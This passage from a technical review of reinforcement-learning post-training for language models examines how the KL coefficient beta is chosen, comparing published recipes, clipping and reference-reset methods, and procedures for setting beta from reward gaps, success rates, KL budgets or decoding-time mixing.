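Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, try to get the effect of a forward KL without sampling from the target. Their method, DMPO, gives each answer in a sampled group a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the answer's reward and α is now a temperature. It also converts the policy's probabilities for those answers into shares, and adds the mean squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss.

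With two correct answers, two wrong ones and α = 0.5, the target shares are 44% for each correct answer and 6% for each wrong one. To prevent long answers from always having tiny shares, DMPO calculates the policy's shares from the average log probability per token. If the two correct answers have 500 tokens each and average −0.2 and −0.4 nats per token, the first is e¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the second, but DMPO's shares for them differ by a factor of only 1.22. The new term can therefore be nearly satisfied while one answer is vastly more likely than the other. For the same reason, the paper's claim that a perfect match makes the policy proportional to exp(r/α) doesn't hold for whole answers.

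The squared error also lacks forward KL's attractive property of becoming infinite when the policy drops an answer. A mode that doesn't appear in the group gets no support.

DMPO improved results on combinatorial problems such as route planning, where many solutions are valid but few are close to the best. Average solution quality, relative to a strong heuristic solver, rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9% on text problems and from 38.4% to 43.1% on problems with images. Mathematics scores rose by 2.0%. These figures measure solution quality, so they are only indirect evidence of greater variety. DMPO assumes that the size of the reward is meaningful. It also keeps GRPO's KL penalty, so a developer has to set beta as well as α and the weight of the new term.

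### Clipping and entropy

Raised upper clipping, often called clip-higher, lets a token's probability grow by up to 28% per round instead of 20%, but still limits a fall to 20%. The upper limit matters mostly for rarer tokens, since a token at 90% can grow by at most 11%. A token at 1% can reach 1.28% in one round instead of 1.2%. Over twenty rounds, a token that starts rare enough can grow 139-fold instead of 38-fold.

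Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, explain why this helps by estimating how each token's update changes the entropy at its position:

change in entropy ≈ −learning rate · A · (1 − π)² · (log π + H)

where A is the token's advantage, π its probability and H the entropy. If H is 1 nat, rewarding a token with a probability of 60% lowers the entropy and rewarding one with a probability of 10% raises it. In their measurements, the tokens that hit the upper clipping limit mostly had updates that would have raised entropy.

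The paper's own method, OPEFO, adds up the increases and decreases in each batch separately, then rescales the updates so that the two totals cancel. If the decreases total 3 and the increases total 1, it multiplies the updates that cause the decreases by 0.5 and those that cause the increases by 1.5. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. "One update" means that GRPO updated the policy once per batch instead of eight times, so clipping had no effect. OPEFO also makes one update per batch.

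| Method | Average accuracy, six benchmarks | AIME 2024 pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, one update | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus of 0.01 | 47.8% | 50.1% |
| GRPO with raised upper clipping | 49.8% | 57.7% |
| OPEFO | 52.4% | 62.4% |

Higher entropy again did not bring better coverage. GRPO with one update solved more AIME problems in 32 attempts than the runs with an entropy bonus or raised clipping, even though its entropy fell almost to zero within 50 steps. Training with the entropy bonus gave the worst coverage, and entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps.

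OPEFO's lead over GRPO with one update is about a third of a problem on AIME, and the figures call for caution. The rescaling averaged only 0.001 over training, so a typical update changed by a tenth of a percent, which makes a gain of 2.3 points in accuracy surprising. A fixed rescaling of 0.001 reached 49.8%, no better than GRPO with one update. The reported pass@k for the entropy bonus also falls from 46.9% at 8 attempts to 43.9% at 16, which can't happen within a single evaluation.

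Raised clipping takes no extra work to implement, and OPEFO takes only a few extra lines of code. Both can be used with any reward that yields a usable advantage. But neither compares the policy to a frozen model, so they can't replace beta in keeping the policy where a learned reward is reliable.

### Balancing strategies

*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) introduces Mesh Learning, which acts on strategies directly. A separate language model suggests four strategies for each training problem, and the policy generates a group of answers for each one. An extra loss term measures, for each strategy, how far the average log probability of its correct answers has risen above the reference's. A softmax turns these rises into shares, and the term penalises the KL divergence from equal shares to the actual ones.

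Suppose the first of two strategies has gained 2 nats and the second none. Their shares are 88% and 12%, so the term pushes the first down and the second up with equal force. If both had gained 2 nats, the term would be zero. Mesh Learning is therefore meant to preserve the reference's odds between strategies, whereas MARA is meant to equalise the odds between good outputs.

Huang and colleagues justify the extra term with a theorem that a large enough reward gap relative to beta overcomes any fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty. The odds formula already implies this for the KL. The theorem treats each strategy's average reward as fixed. If two equally common strategies succeed 90% and 80% of the time, it gives odds of e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, in favor of the first at beta = 0.01. But if the policy can also remove the errors within each strategy, the target odds are only 0.9 to 0.8. The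 theorem therefore describes a model that can switch strategies more easily than it can improve them, which may well be realistic early in training.

The table gives average accuracy over four attempts for Qwen3-4B. GPQA is the set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Method | AIME 2026 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% | 38.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 43.3% | 40.0% | 82.2% | 42.3% |
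| GRPO with Jensen–Shannon penalty | 40.0% | 43.3% | 81.8% | 44.8% |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7% | 48.3% | 86.8% | 47.9% |

Mesh Learning's advantage grew to about 30 points on both AIME exams at 128 attempts. Its accuracy held steady in long runs, while several of the other methods eventually had a sudden drop. The Jensen–Shannon results are a partial independent check on *The Choice of Divergence*. They show no consistent benefit in accuracy, but they don't test coverage.

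The suggested approaches alone don't seem to explain the gain, because adding them to ordinary GRPO changed little. But that comparison needs repeating, because GRPO's scores with and without them are identical to one decimal place on AIME 2025 and MATH-500 for both Qwen models tested, which would be an odd coincidence.

Mesh Learning takes more setup than the other methods because it needs a capable second model to propose strategies for the whole training set. It also needs a checker because the balancing term uses only correct answers, which means the term doesn't protect a strategy that never succeeds. The term responds only to differences between strategies, so it does nothing if they all drift away from the reference together. Limiting that drift still requires a KL penalty with a suitable beta.

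## The values of beta in published training recipes

Most of the methods above still require the developer to choose beta, and published recipes are a natural place to look for a value. Recipes from the preference-training era usually include a KL penalty, while recent recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents mostly set beta to 0.

In the table, "positive" means that the recipe used a penalty but the entry doesn't give its size, and a dash means that no value is given.

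| Year | Recipe | Reward | Beta | Penalty | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Learned | Fixed in some runs, adjusted in others | In the reward, against the starting model | Variety, coherence, and staying where the reward model is valid |
| 2022 | InstructGPT | Learned | Positive | In the reward, against the starting model | – |
| 2024 | DeepSeekMath | Learned | Positive | In the loss, against a reference that is reset | – |
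| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Checker, for reasoning | Positive | In the loss, against a reference that is reset | – |
| 2025 | DAPO | Checker | 0 | None | – |
| 2025 | Liu and colleagues (Dr. GRPO) | Checker | 0 | None | A rule-based checker stays reliable far from the start |
| 2025 | Kimi K2 | – | – | Implicit, against the most recent policy | – |
| 2026 | GLM-5, reasoning stage | Correct or incorrect | 0 | None | Faster improvement |
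| 2026 | TMax | Tests of the finished task | 0 | None | Higher reward |
| 2026 | open-instruct, default | Depends on the run | 0.05 | In the loss, against a reference model | – |

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open-weight model, lists a hyperparameter β = 2 for its reasoning stage. This β is the bound of a filter described below, and the recipe has no KL coefficient.

Lambert gives 0.05 as the current default in open-instruct, a public codebase for post-training, but people who work with the code often override it. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) extended open-instruct to train agents that work in a computer's terminal, and set the coefficient to 0. Beta was also 0 in an open-instruct GRPO run that Lambert presents as healthy. Over about a million episodes, the run's reward climbed while its KL from the reference model rose and then fluctuated.

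### Why the penalty went away

In preference training, the usual argument for a KL penalty is that it keeps the policy where the reward model is valid, which Ziegler and colleagues had already argued. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the same reason for the penalty in its objective, which has the 1 − beta weighting that Lee and colleagues used.

The KL penalty alone did not preserve all of the model's abilities in one of the best-known recipes that uses it, InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model for following instructions. OpenAI also kept training the model on ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning. According to a passage Lambert quotes, this was done to repair lost performance on public language benchmarks.

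A KL penalty is less necessary for keeping the reward reliable when a checker scores the outputs, because checkers stay reliable even when the policy is far from the reference model. The penalty then mainly slows the policy's improvement. *GLM-5* removes the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement". Ivison and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

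A policy trained without a penalty may also stay closer to its starting point than expected. Lambert summarises work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach ones with a low KL from the original. The amount a model forgot of its older tasks also correlated closely with that KL (R² = 0.96). This helps explain why dropping the penalty hasn't ruined these models. It gives less assurance that a policy will keep all its modes, since a policy can lose one of two methods with a KL of only a tenth of a nat.

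The label "no penalty" can also apply to only one stage of a recipe. After its reasoning and agent stages, GLM-5 goes through a general stage in which some of the rewards are learned. According to the GLM-5 report, one type of reward model used here is open to exploitation, so the recipe mixes several types of reward to limit this. The report also says that training only on model-generated text tends to produce verbose, formulaic answers. The recipe adds human-written responses to counter this loss of variety, and the report does not mention beta in this context.

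The last stage of GLM-5 then brings back something very like a KL penalty. Training on one objective after another had eroded earlier skills, so the developers use the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers. The policy writes an answer, and each token gets the advantage

log π_teacher − log π

This is the k1 estimator with its sign reversed and a teacher in place of the reference. On average, it reduces the reverse KL between the policy's distribution and the teacher's at each token, and it is the only reward. The GLM-5 recipe therefore lets the policy move freely during reasoning training and pulls it back towards several earlier models at the end.

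### Limits on distance from the sampling policy

In long runs with tools, a different problem is that the update treats an answer as coming from the current policy when a somewhat different policy generated it. A fast program generates the answers and a separate one computes the gradients, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. In asynchronous training, generation continues while the model updates, so the weights differ too. Lambert argues that for agents this mismatch, not distance from the starting model, has become the failure that matters. In the TMax runs, instability grew after about 10 turns of interaction and didn't appear below 5.

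The gap can itself cause a collapse. GLM-5 uses a form of attention that selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions for each token. When the selection code was non-deterministic, performance fell drastically within a few steps of reinforcement learning, and entropy dropped sharply. The developers fixed this by switching to a slower, deterministic sorting operation. Someone who looked only at the entropy curve might well have increased beta instead.

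IcePop is one filter for such mismatches. For every token it computes the ratio

ρ = probability in the training program / probability in the generating program

with both programs running the policy that wrote the answer. In GLM-5's reasoning stage, a token counts towards the update, weighted by ρ, only if ρ lies between 1/2 and 2. Otherwise its weight is zero.

TMax uses DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimisation), which masks tokens based on an estimate of total variation, and sets the threshold at 0.1. The simplest version of this estimate considers only whether the sampled token appears, so it equals the absolute difference between the token's two probabilities.

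IcePop's rule uses the ratio of a token's two probabilities and DPPO's uses the difference, so they treat rare and common tokens differently. A token whose probability rises from 0.1% to 0.3% has a ratio of 3, so a filter with IcePop's bounds would drop it, but DPPO would keep it because the difference is only 0.002. A token that rises from 50% to 65% has a ratio of 1.3, which is inside IcePop's bounds, but its difference of 0.15 exceeds DPPO's threshold. The argument for using the difference is that the ratios of rare tokens are noisy.

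Neither rule keeps the policy close to its starting point. If the two programs agreed perfectly, IcePop's ratio would be 1 for every token throughout the run, however far the model had moved. DPPO limits movement but, like PPO's clipping, only relative to the policy that generated the sample, which in TMax can be up to four steps behind the one being trained. A token's probability can therefore rise from 5% to 95% in ten moves of nine percentage points without any move reaching the threshold.

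GLM-5's agent stage masks any token whose probability ratio between the current policy and the one that generated it falls outside a set band. It also discards an answer if the oldest model version that wrote part of it is too far behind the current one. These rules make the gradient more reliable, but they don't reward a policy for using five methods instead of one.

### References that move

Some recipes reset the reference to a recent policy during training, a middle ground between freezing the reference and having none. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) place both DeepSeek recipes in the table in this group. They also classify the methods behind Moonshot AI's Kimi models as resetting the reference implicitly.

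This seems to contradict Lambert, who says that the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. For the methods that Huang and colleagues analyse, the difference is largely one of description. Those methods use a squared loss that fits the log ratio between the new policy and the most recent one to the reward minus a baseline. With a coefficient beta on the log ratio, a perfect fit gives

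π_new(y) = π_recent(y) · exp((r(y) − baseline)/beta)

which is the target-policy formula with the most recent policy as the reference. No frozen model is involved, so Lambert is right about that, but the loss still restrains each round. Huang and colleagues analyse methods published in 2025, so their account doesn't settle what K3 does.

A moving reference changes what beta means. If training reaches its target in every round, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/beta) again. After n rounds the policy is proportional to

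π_ref(y) · exp(n · r(y)/beta)

where π_ref is the original starting model. So n rounds at beta lead to the same policy as one round at beta/n. In the earlier example with four answers, one round at beta = 1 gives the best answer 8.1%. Ten rounds give it 34.3%, as a fixed reference would at beta = 0.1, and a hundred rounds give it 99.99%. A beta of 1 looks very cautious, but with enough resets it permits complete collapse. With rewards of 0 or 1 the same process leads to the filtered reference.

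Huang and colleagues recommend resets to keep the best answer from becoming rare during training, a reason that has little to do with variety. They construct a problem in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Ordinary gradient ascent still makes that answer exponentially rare before it recovers, even though the gradients are exact and the average reward rises throughout. A penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't prevent this, because the penalty has to be weak for the policy to finish close to the highest possible reward, and a weak penalty has a noticeable effect only once the best answer has almost vanished. Resets allow a much stronger penalty in each round, because the policy only has to move a short distance each time.

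They call this failure coverage collapse, and it differs from the loss of modes. They measure coverage by the average number of attempts needed to produce a best answer, so a policy that always repeats the same best answer has perfect coverage but no variety. The construction also needs answers with partial rewards, because on a single prompt with a reward of 0 or 1, the average reward is the probability of being correct, and one can't fall while the other rises.

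### Reading 0.05 and 0.001 through the theory

With a binary checker and a frozen reference, open-instruct's beta of 0.05 and the 0.001 that GX-Chen and colleagues call common give practically the same target policy. For any ordinary base success rate, both targets are nearly identical to the reference filtered to responses that pass the checker. At beta = 0.05, the target's odds of success are e²⁰, or about 485 million, times the reference's, so a prompt that the reference solves once in a million attempts has a target success rate of 99.8%. At beta = 0.001, the multiplier is e¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 435 digits.

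During training, however, the two values of beta differ greatly in how strongly they discourage collapse. Suppose one method accounts for a tenth of the reference's correct proofs. A policy that uses only this method, with its usual variety of wording, has a KL divergence from the reference 2.3 nats higher than that of the filtered reference. At beta = 0.05, dropping all the other methods lowers the objective by 0.115, as much as losing 11.5 points of accuracy would. At beta = 0.001 it lowers the objective by only 0.0023, or about a quarter of a point, which a slight advantage in accuracy outweighs.

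The pull back towards a lost answer is also fifty times weaker at 0.001 than at 0.05. In the earlier calculation for two equally likely answers, the neglected answer recovers by one nat per 14,000 steps at 0.05 and per 700,000 steps at 0.001. Those step counts depend on a toy problem's learning rate and don't carry over to a real model, but a TMax run lasts only 500 steps.

So at 0.001 the target is a poor guide to the policy a developer will actually get. The length of the run, the size of its steps and the prompts it contains probably matter more. Run length mattered in TMax, whose early runs often collapsed after 300 steps. Ivison and colleagues evaluate a checkpoint every 100 steps and report the one that scores best on the easier of their two main benchmarks, partly to avoid penalising training sets on which the model collapses later. In those runs, choosing when to stop provided some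 of the protection against collapse that one might have expected from a KL penalty.

With a learned reward, beta values of 0.001 and 0.05 define very different target policies. A reward gap of 0.1 leads to odds of e¹⁰⁰ to 1 at beta = 0.001, but only about 7 to 1 at 0.05. Copying a coefficient from a reasoning recipe into preference training is therefore much riskier than copying it into another reasoning run.

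### How much a recipe proves

A published recipe shows that a combination of settings worked by its developers' measures, but it seldom shows what beta contributed. *GLM-5* reports stable gains in mathematics, science, code and tool use after removing the penalty, but describes no matching run with the penalty. The remark about the penalty in TMax had no supporting figures, and the current version of the paper omits it.

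Recipes also change many other settings along with beta. TMax combines a beta of 0 with DPPO, groups of 32 answers, higher numerical precision in the model's last layer, and a filter that removes groups whose answers all earn the same reward. Ivison and colleagues found that groups of 32 were more stable than groups of 8 at the same total batch size, and they preferred DPPO to GRPO for its stability in pilot runs. Someone who copies only the beta of 0 omits several settings that helped keep those runs stable. Huang and colleagues note that even the recipes for leading open models show little agreement on which objective to optimise, so there isn't really a standard recipe in which to vary beta.

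The largest gap in these recipes is that they mostly don't include a measurement of lost diversity. The main results for the trained TMax models are average scores over three trials. The paper's pass@k curves are for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, which the team used to gauge the difficulty of its tasks. A TMax model could have lost half its ways of solving a task without any change in its average score. Developers who wanted one reliable solution per task may reasonably not mind, but a developer who plans to sample many attempts or train the model further needs to know how much diversity was lost.

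## Procedures for setting beta

Published values of beta depend too heavily on the rest of the training setup to be copied safely, so a developer has to calculate a value from the rewards or find one by experiment. Some of the procedures below need only samples from the reference model, and others need one or more training runs.

### A range from reward gaps

With a graded reward, two requirements limit beta from opposite sides. The best acceptable answer shouldn't crowd out the worst acceptable one, which calls for a large beta. Bad answers should stay rare, which calls for a small one. For answers that the reference gives equally often, the odds formula turns these requirements into

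beta ≥ (reward gap between the best and worst acceptable answers) / ln R

beta ≤ (reward gap between the worst acceptable answer and the best bad one) / ln S

R is the highest tolerable odds of the best acceptable answer against the worst acceptable one, and 1/S is the highest tolerable odds of a bad answer against the worst acceptable one. Suppose the reward gap is 0.2 between the best and worst acceptable answers, and 0.8 between the worst acceptable answer and a bad one. With R = 10 and S = 1,000, beta must then lie between 0.2/ln 10 = 0.087 and 0.8/ln 1,000 = 0.116.

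To find the reward gaps, a developer can sample answers from the reference model on about a hundred prompts, ask people to mark each answer as acceptable or bad, and score the answers with the reward model. The developer compares scores only between answers to the same prompt. This gives each prompt its own range of beta values, and the best single beta falls inside as many of these ranges as possible.

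If the reference policy doesn't give the answers equal probability, ln R and ln S need to be corrected using its log odds. The corrected ln R is ln R minus the log odds of the best acceptable answer over the worst acceptable one. The corrected ln S is ln S plus the log odds of the bad answer over the worst acceptable one. In the earlier prompt with four answers, the reference policy makes the best answer one-sixth as likely as the worst acceptable one, and the bad answer 1.67 times as likely. The range for beta becomes 0.049 to 0.108.

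The range is empty if the ratio of the acceptable gap to the bad gap is more than ln R/ln S, which is one third for the values above. For example, if the bad answer scores 0.3 instead of 0, its gap shrinks to 0.5 and beta can be at most 0.072, but the other requirement still sets a minimum of 0.087. Relaxing R to 20 gives a narrow range from 0.067 to 0.072, and relaxing S to 100 instead gives one from 0.087 to 0.109. A large number of bad answers can also empty the range. With a hundred of them, each as common under the reference as the worst acceptable answer, keeping their total below 1/1,000 limits beta to 0.069 even with a gap of 0.8. If no tolerable R and S give a usable range, the rewards have to change, for instance by raising the rewards of rare good answers, as MARA does.

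The calculation describes the target policy, and the direct evidence for it comes from small problems, such as a two-mode simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues in which the policy switched modes where the formula predicted. Diversity fell as beta rose in the summarisation runs of Kirk and colleagues, which is a reason for caution. Samples from the reference policy also won't include the rare outputs that a learned reward badly overrates, so the real gap between good and bad answers may be smaller than the measured one, or even negative.

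GRPO causes a further problem by dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, which changes the effective beta during training. In the four-answer example, the standard deviation is 0.43 under the reference but only 0.08 at the target for beta = 0.1, so the effective beta would fall about fivefold. It could not stay within the range, because the upper end is only 2.2 times the lower end. Dividing all rewards by one fixed constant avoids this.

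### Beta from a target success rate

With a reward of 0 or 1, all acceptable answers score the same, so the gap method gives no lower limit for beta. The formula for a target success rate gives a definite value. Dymetman suggests running the checker on a batch of samples from the reference model to estimate its success rate p, then calculating the beta that raises the success rate from p to the target.

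The calculation tolerates errors in p fairly well, because an error in the estimated log odds moves the target's log odds by the same amount. Suppose the true success rate is 10% and the developer wants 90%, which requires a beta of 0.228. An estimate of 5% gives a beta of 0.194 and an actual target of 95%. An estimate of 20% gives a beta of 0.279 and an actual target of 80%. If none of the samples is correct, the formula gives a beta of 0, so the developer needs more samples or a small correction. For example, adding half a success and half a failure to a count of 0 out of 16 gives an estimate of 2.9% and a beta of 0.18.

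For a training set with mixed difficulty, the developer should estimate p for each prompt, calculate each prompt's target at a trial beta, and adjust beta until the average target is right. In the earlier example, where half the prompts start at 19% and half at 1%, this gives a beta of about 0.165 instead of the misleading 0.228. The targets are then 99% and 81%.

Under GRPO with large groups, the target success rate may be unreachable. By Mroueh's formula, a prompt that starts at a 10% success rate either settles below about 79% or rises to nearly 100%, because the effective beta falls as the success rate approaches 1. No fixed beta holds it at 90%. The formula for the target success rate is therefore better suited to code that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

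This procedure sets accuracy directly and protects variety only indirectly. A modest accuracy target allows a beta large enough to discourage narrowing during training. If success stays near 100%, dropping every method except one that makes up a tenth of the correct answers lowers the objective by about half a point of reward at beta = 0.228, but by almost nothing at 0.001. In Dymetman's bigram experiment, the policy kept three sequences at beta = 0.2 and only one at 0.1. With a larger beta, the developer must accept some wrong answers that a smaller one would have removed.

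### A KL budget and a controller

A developer can also choose a distance from the reference and let the training code adjust beta to reach it. Ziegler and colleagues did this because runs with the same beta and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. Their rule is

error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

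new beta = old beta · (1 + 0.1 · error)

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (Ziegler et al., 2019) adjusts beta during training to keep the KL near a target, which was 8 nats in one experiment. The error is the measured KL minus the target, divided by the target, and is limited to between -0.2 and 0.2. Each update multiplies beta by 1 plus a tenth of the error. If the measured KL is 13 nats and beta is 0.1, the error is 0.625, which is cut to 0.2, and beta rises to 0.102. At 8.8 nats, the error would be 0.1 and beta would rise to 0.101. No single update can change beta by more than 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

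Schulman and colleagues had used a coarser rule for the KL penalty they tested with PPO. It doubles the coefficient when the measured KL is more than 1.5 times the target and halves it when the KL is less than the target divided by 1.5. They measured KL from the previous policy, but the rule can also control KL from the reference policy. With a target of 8 nats, beta stays the same between 5.3 and 12 nats, but at 13 nats it doubles, for example from 0.1 to 0.2.

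Ziegler and colleagues' rule multiplies the previous beta at each update, so past errors accumulate in beta's logarithm. In control engineering terms, this is integral control, although they call it proportional. The advantage is that beta keeps moving until the KL reaches the target. The disadvantage is a slow start followed by an overshoot. Training begins at a KL of zero, far below the target, so the controller cuts beta by 2% at every update. After 100 such updates, beta is 13% of its initial value, and the KL may overshoot the target before beta recovers. Holding beta constant until the KL first reaches the target avoids most of this.

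A proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller also responds to the current error and to how fast the error is changing, which can reduce overshoot. It has three gains to tune instead of one, and the rate of change is hard to measure when each KL estimate comes from a small batch.

For a learned reward, the natural KL budget is the KL at which held-out quality peaks in a trial run. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used a cruder limit. It combined an adaptive controller with starting coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded every run that ended above 20 nats, because higher KL had tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward. A suitable limit depends on answer length. Ziegler's budget of 8 nats covered 24 tokens, or a third of a nat per token, while the same budget over a 1,000-token answer allows 0.008 nats per token.

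A fixed KL budget doesn't ensure diversity, because it limits how far the policy moves from the reference but not how much of that movement comes from lost diversity. Suppose the reference succeeds half the time on a prompt and the budget is 2.3 nats. Always answering correctly takes only 0.69 nats. The other 1.6 are enough to confine the policy to a fifth of the reference's correct answers. The budget is also an average over prompts, so the policy can narrow far more on some prompts than on others.

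With a binary reward, a controller can encourage narrowing. The target policy's KL never exceeds −ln p, where p is the reference policy's success rate, however small beta gets. If the KL budget is larger than that, a policy close to its target stays under budget, and the controller keeps lowering beta until almost nothing opposes the drift towards the most common answer. It is safer to treat the budget as a ceiling and let the controller raise beta above its starting value and bring it back down, but never below that value. The KL formula for binary rewards gives a reasonable ceiling, such as 1.76 nats for a prompt whose success rate should rise from 10% to 90%, plus an allowance for changes in wording.

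### Lowering beta during training

A decaying schedule is based on the idea that the penalty matters most early in training, when the policy still has alternatives to lose. Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, tested such a schedule on Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model that they trained with GRPO to answer questions by writing database queries. Beta was 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and 0 after that. A comparison run kept beta at 0 throughout.

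The run with the schedule scored 2.09 percentage points higher than the unpenalised run when each answer was decoded greedily, and 1.96 points higher with a majority vote over 16 samples. Entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20 with the schedule and to 0.10 without it. In the unpenalised run, entropy collapsed within 40 steps and accuracy stalled, while the run with the schedule was still improving after step 100.

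The gain is 32 of the benchmark's 1,534 questions, and Kakkar and colleagues report no repeat runs with other seeds. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so at a success rate of 50% their beta of 0.005 is equivalent to about 0.0025 on a reward of 0 or 1. It would be surprising if such a weak penalty had so large an effect within 40 steps. They also ran no comparison with a constant positive beta, so it is unclear whether the decay helped or any small penalty would have done as well.

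Pass@k was not reported for the run without a penalty. On the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, reinforcement learning with the beta schedule raised pass@16 only from 76.9% to 77.2%. Supervised training on verified solutions to hard questions raised it to 81.3%, and reinforcement learning after that brought it to 81.9%. Preparing the starting model may therefore widen coverage more than any schedule for beta.

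Once beta decays to 0, the policy can drift for the rest of the run, so a decaying schedule makes most sense with a planned stopping point. The obvious variant to test is decaying beta to a small positive value instead.

### Resetting the reference

A developer can also keep beta high and periodically reset the reference to the current policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared resets every 200 steps with fixed values of beta on Reddit summaries. A gold reward model judged the summaries, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. For the smallest Pythia model, they searched betas from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets and from 0.03 to 0.08 without them. The table shows how often the gold reward model preferred the trained model's summary to the dataset's own.

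| Model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In theory, i rounds at beta are equivalent to one round at beta/i. To test whether this explains the gain from resets, Ackermann and colleagues trained the smallest Pythia model with a fixed reference and a coefficient that fell to beta/i in round i. This schedule did better than a constant beta but not as well as resets. They also compared a run at a constant 0.06 with a run with resets at 0.3, at a point where the two should in theory roughly match. Both reached similar scores on the reward model used in training, but the judge scored the run with resets significantly higher, so the path of training evidently matters as well as the target. Ackermann and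 colleagues attribute this to long rounds settling in flat regions, where small changes to the model hardly affect the reward and the reward model is more accurate.

The advantage didn't carry over to general instructions. On the AlpacaFarm dataset, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, resets scored 17.4% against 16.9% for a plain KL penalty with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, but 27.1% against 27.6% with 1.5 billion parameters and 49.2% against 52.8% with 3 billion. These differences are uncertain, because when the researchers repeated the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, including the reward model, results ranged from 25.1% to 38.5% for the plain penalty and from 22.3% to 42.4% for resets. They did not measure diversity in either setting.

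Resets also make it easy to lose track of distance. Each round starts from a KL of zero relative to the new reference, but the log ratios from successive rounds add up:

log(π_n/π_ref) = log(π_1/π_ref) + log(π_2/π_1) + … + log(π_n/π_(n−1))

where π_n is the policy at the end of round n and π_ref is the original reference. In the four-answer example, the policy after ten exact rounds at beta = 1 is 0.99 nats from the original reference but only 0.003 nats from the policy of the round before. A dashboard that plots the KL from the latest reference would show almost no movement. Developers who use resets should therefore keep the original model and measure the KL from it as well. They also need to budget for long rounds, since Ackermann and colleagues found that more steps per round generally helped, and that the benefit appeared only after the reward had levelled off.

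### Adjusting beta after training

One trained policy can stand in for policies trained at other betas. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from the target-policy formula. If π is the target at beta, then exp(r/beta) is proportional to π/π_ref, so the target at beta/w is proportional to

π_ref(y) · (π(y)/π_ref(y))^w

The developer chooses the weight w. Setting w = 0 gives the reference, w = 1 gives the trained policy, and w = 2 gives the policy for half the original beta. In the four-answer example, applying w = 2 to the target for beta = 0.1 gives B, C and D probabilities of 7%, 27% and 66%, the same as the target for beta = 0.05.

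A language model can't normalise this expression over all possible answers, so the method applies it to each next token. Both models process the text so far and produce logits, the raw scores that a softmax turns into token probabilities. The next token then comes from

softmax(w · policy logits + (1 − w) · reference logits)

In the main test, Liu and colleagues trained a summariser at beta = 0.1, used mixing to imitate betas from 0.2 down to 0.01, and trained a separate model at each of these values. On 1,000 posts, a language model judge gave the mixed and retrained models generally similar win rates, even for w above 1. With both methods, some betas below 0.1 produced better summaries.

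Larger weights were less reliable elsewhere. In a task of rewriting lists of arguments as prose, w = 2 reduced invented content, but w = 5 produced verbatim copying and stray strings of characters. A 7-billion-parameter chat model also began to lose coherence at w = 10.

The approximation can be badly wrong when w is large. In the earlier example of a uniformly good mode and a mode with a few excellent outputs, the target favours the first by 22 to 1 at beta = 0.1 but the second by 220 to 1 at beta = 0.01. If the first token determines the mode, mixing at w = 10 raises the 22-to-1 odds to the tenth power, which favours the first mode by about 3 × 10¹³ to 1. At w = 0.5 the error is small, since mixing gives odds of 4.7 to 1 and the correct odds are 6.6 to 1. Training at the smallest beta of interest and mixing back towards the reference is therefore safer than training at a large beta and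 extrapolating.

Mixing back can also restore some lost variety. If training has pushed one of two equally good answers down to 0.1%, and the reference gives them equal probability, w = 0.5 brings it back to about 3% and w = 0.1 to a third. Mixing also brings back the bad answers. The formula assumes that the policy matches its target, so if the policy has collapsed beyond that target, beta/w doesn't predict what retraining would produce.

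Running two models doubles the decoding time and memory. Liu and colleagues suggest using the mixtures to find promising beta values and retraining only at those. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to match the mixed next-token probabilities, which avoids the extra time and memory when the model is in use. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the same formula during DPO training. It estimates the policy at a slightly lower and a slightly higher beta, picks the lower, current, or higher value for each preference pair, and carries the batch's average into the next step.

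### A sweep at equal KL

All of these methods leave some uncertainty about what training will do, so the last step should be a sweep:

1. Fix the reward scale. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference's outputs. Whatever the choice, the same scaling, estimator and length averaging should apply to every run.
2. Use the reward gaps or the target success rate to choose a central value, and train on a logarithmic grid around it, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Add a run at 0, and repeat at least the most promising settings with other seeds.
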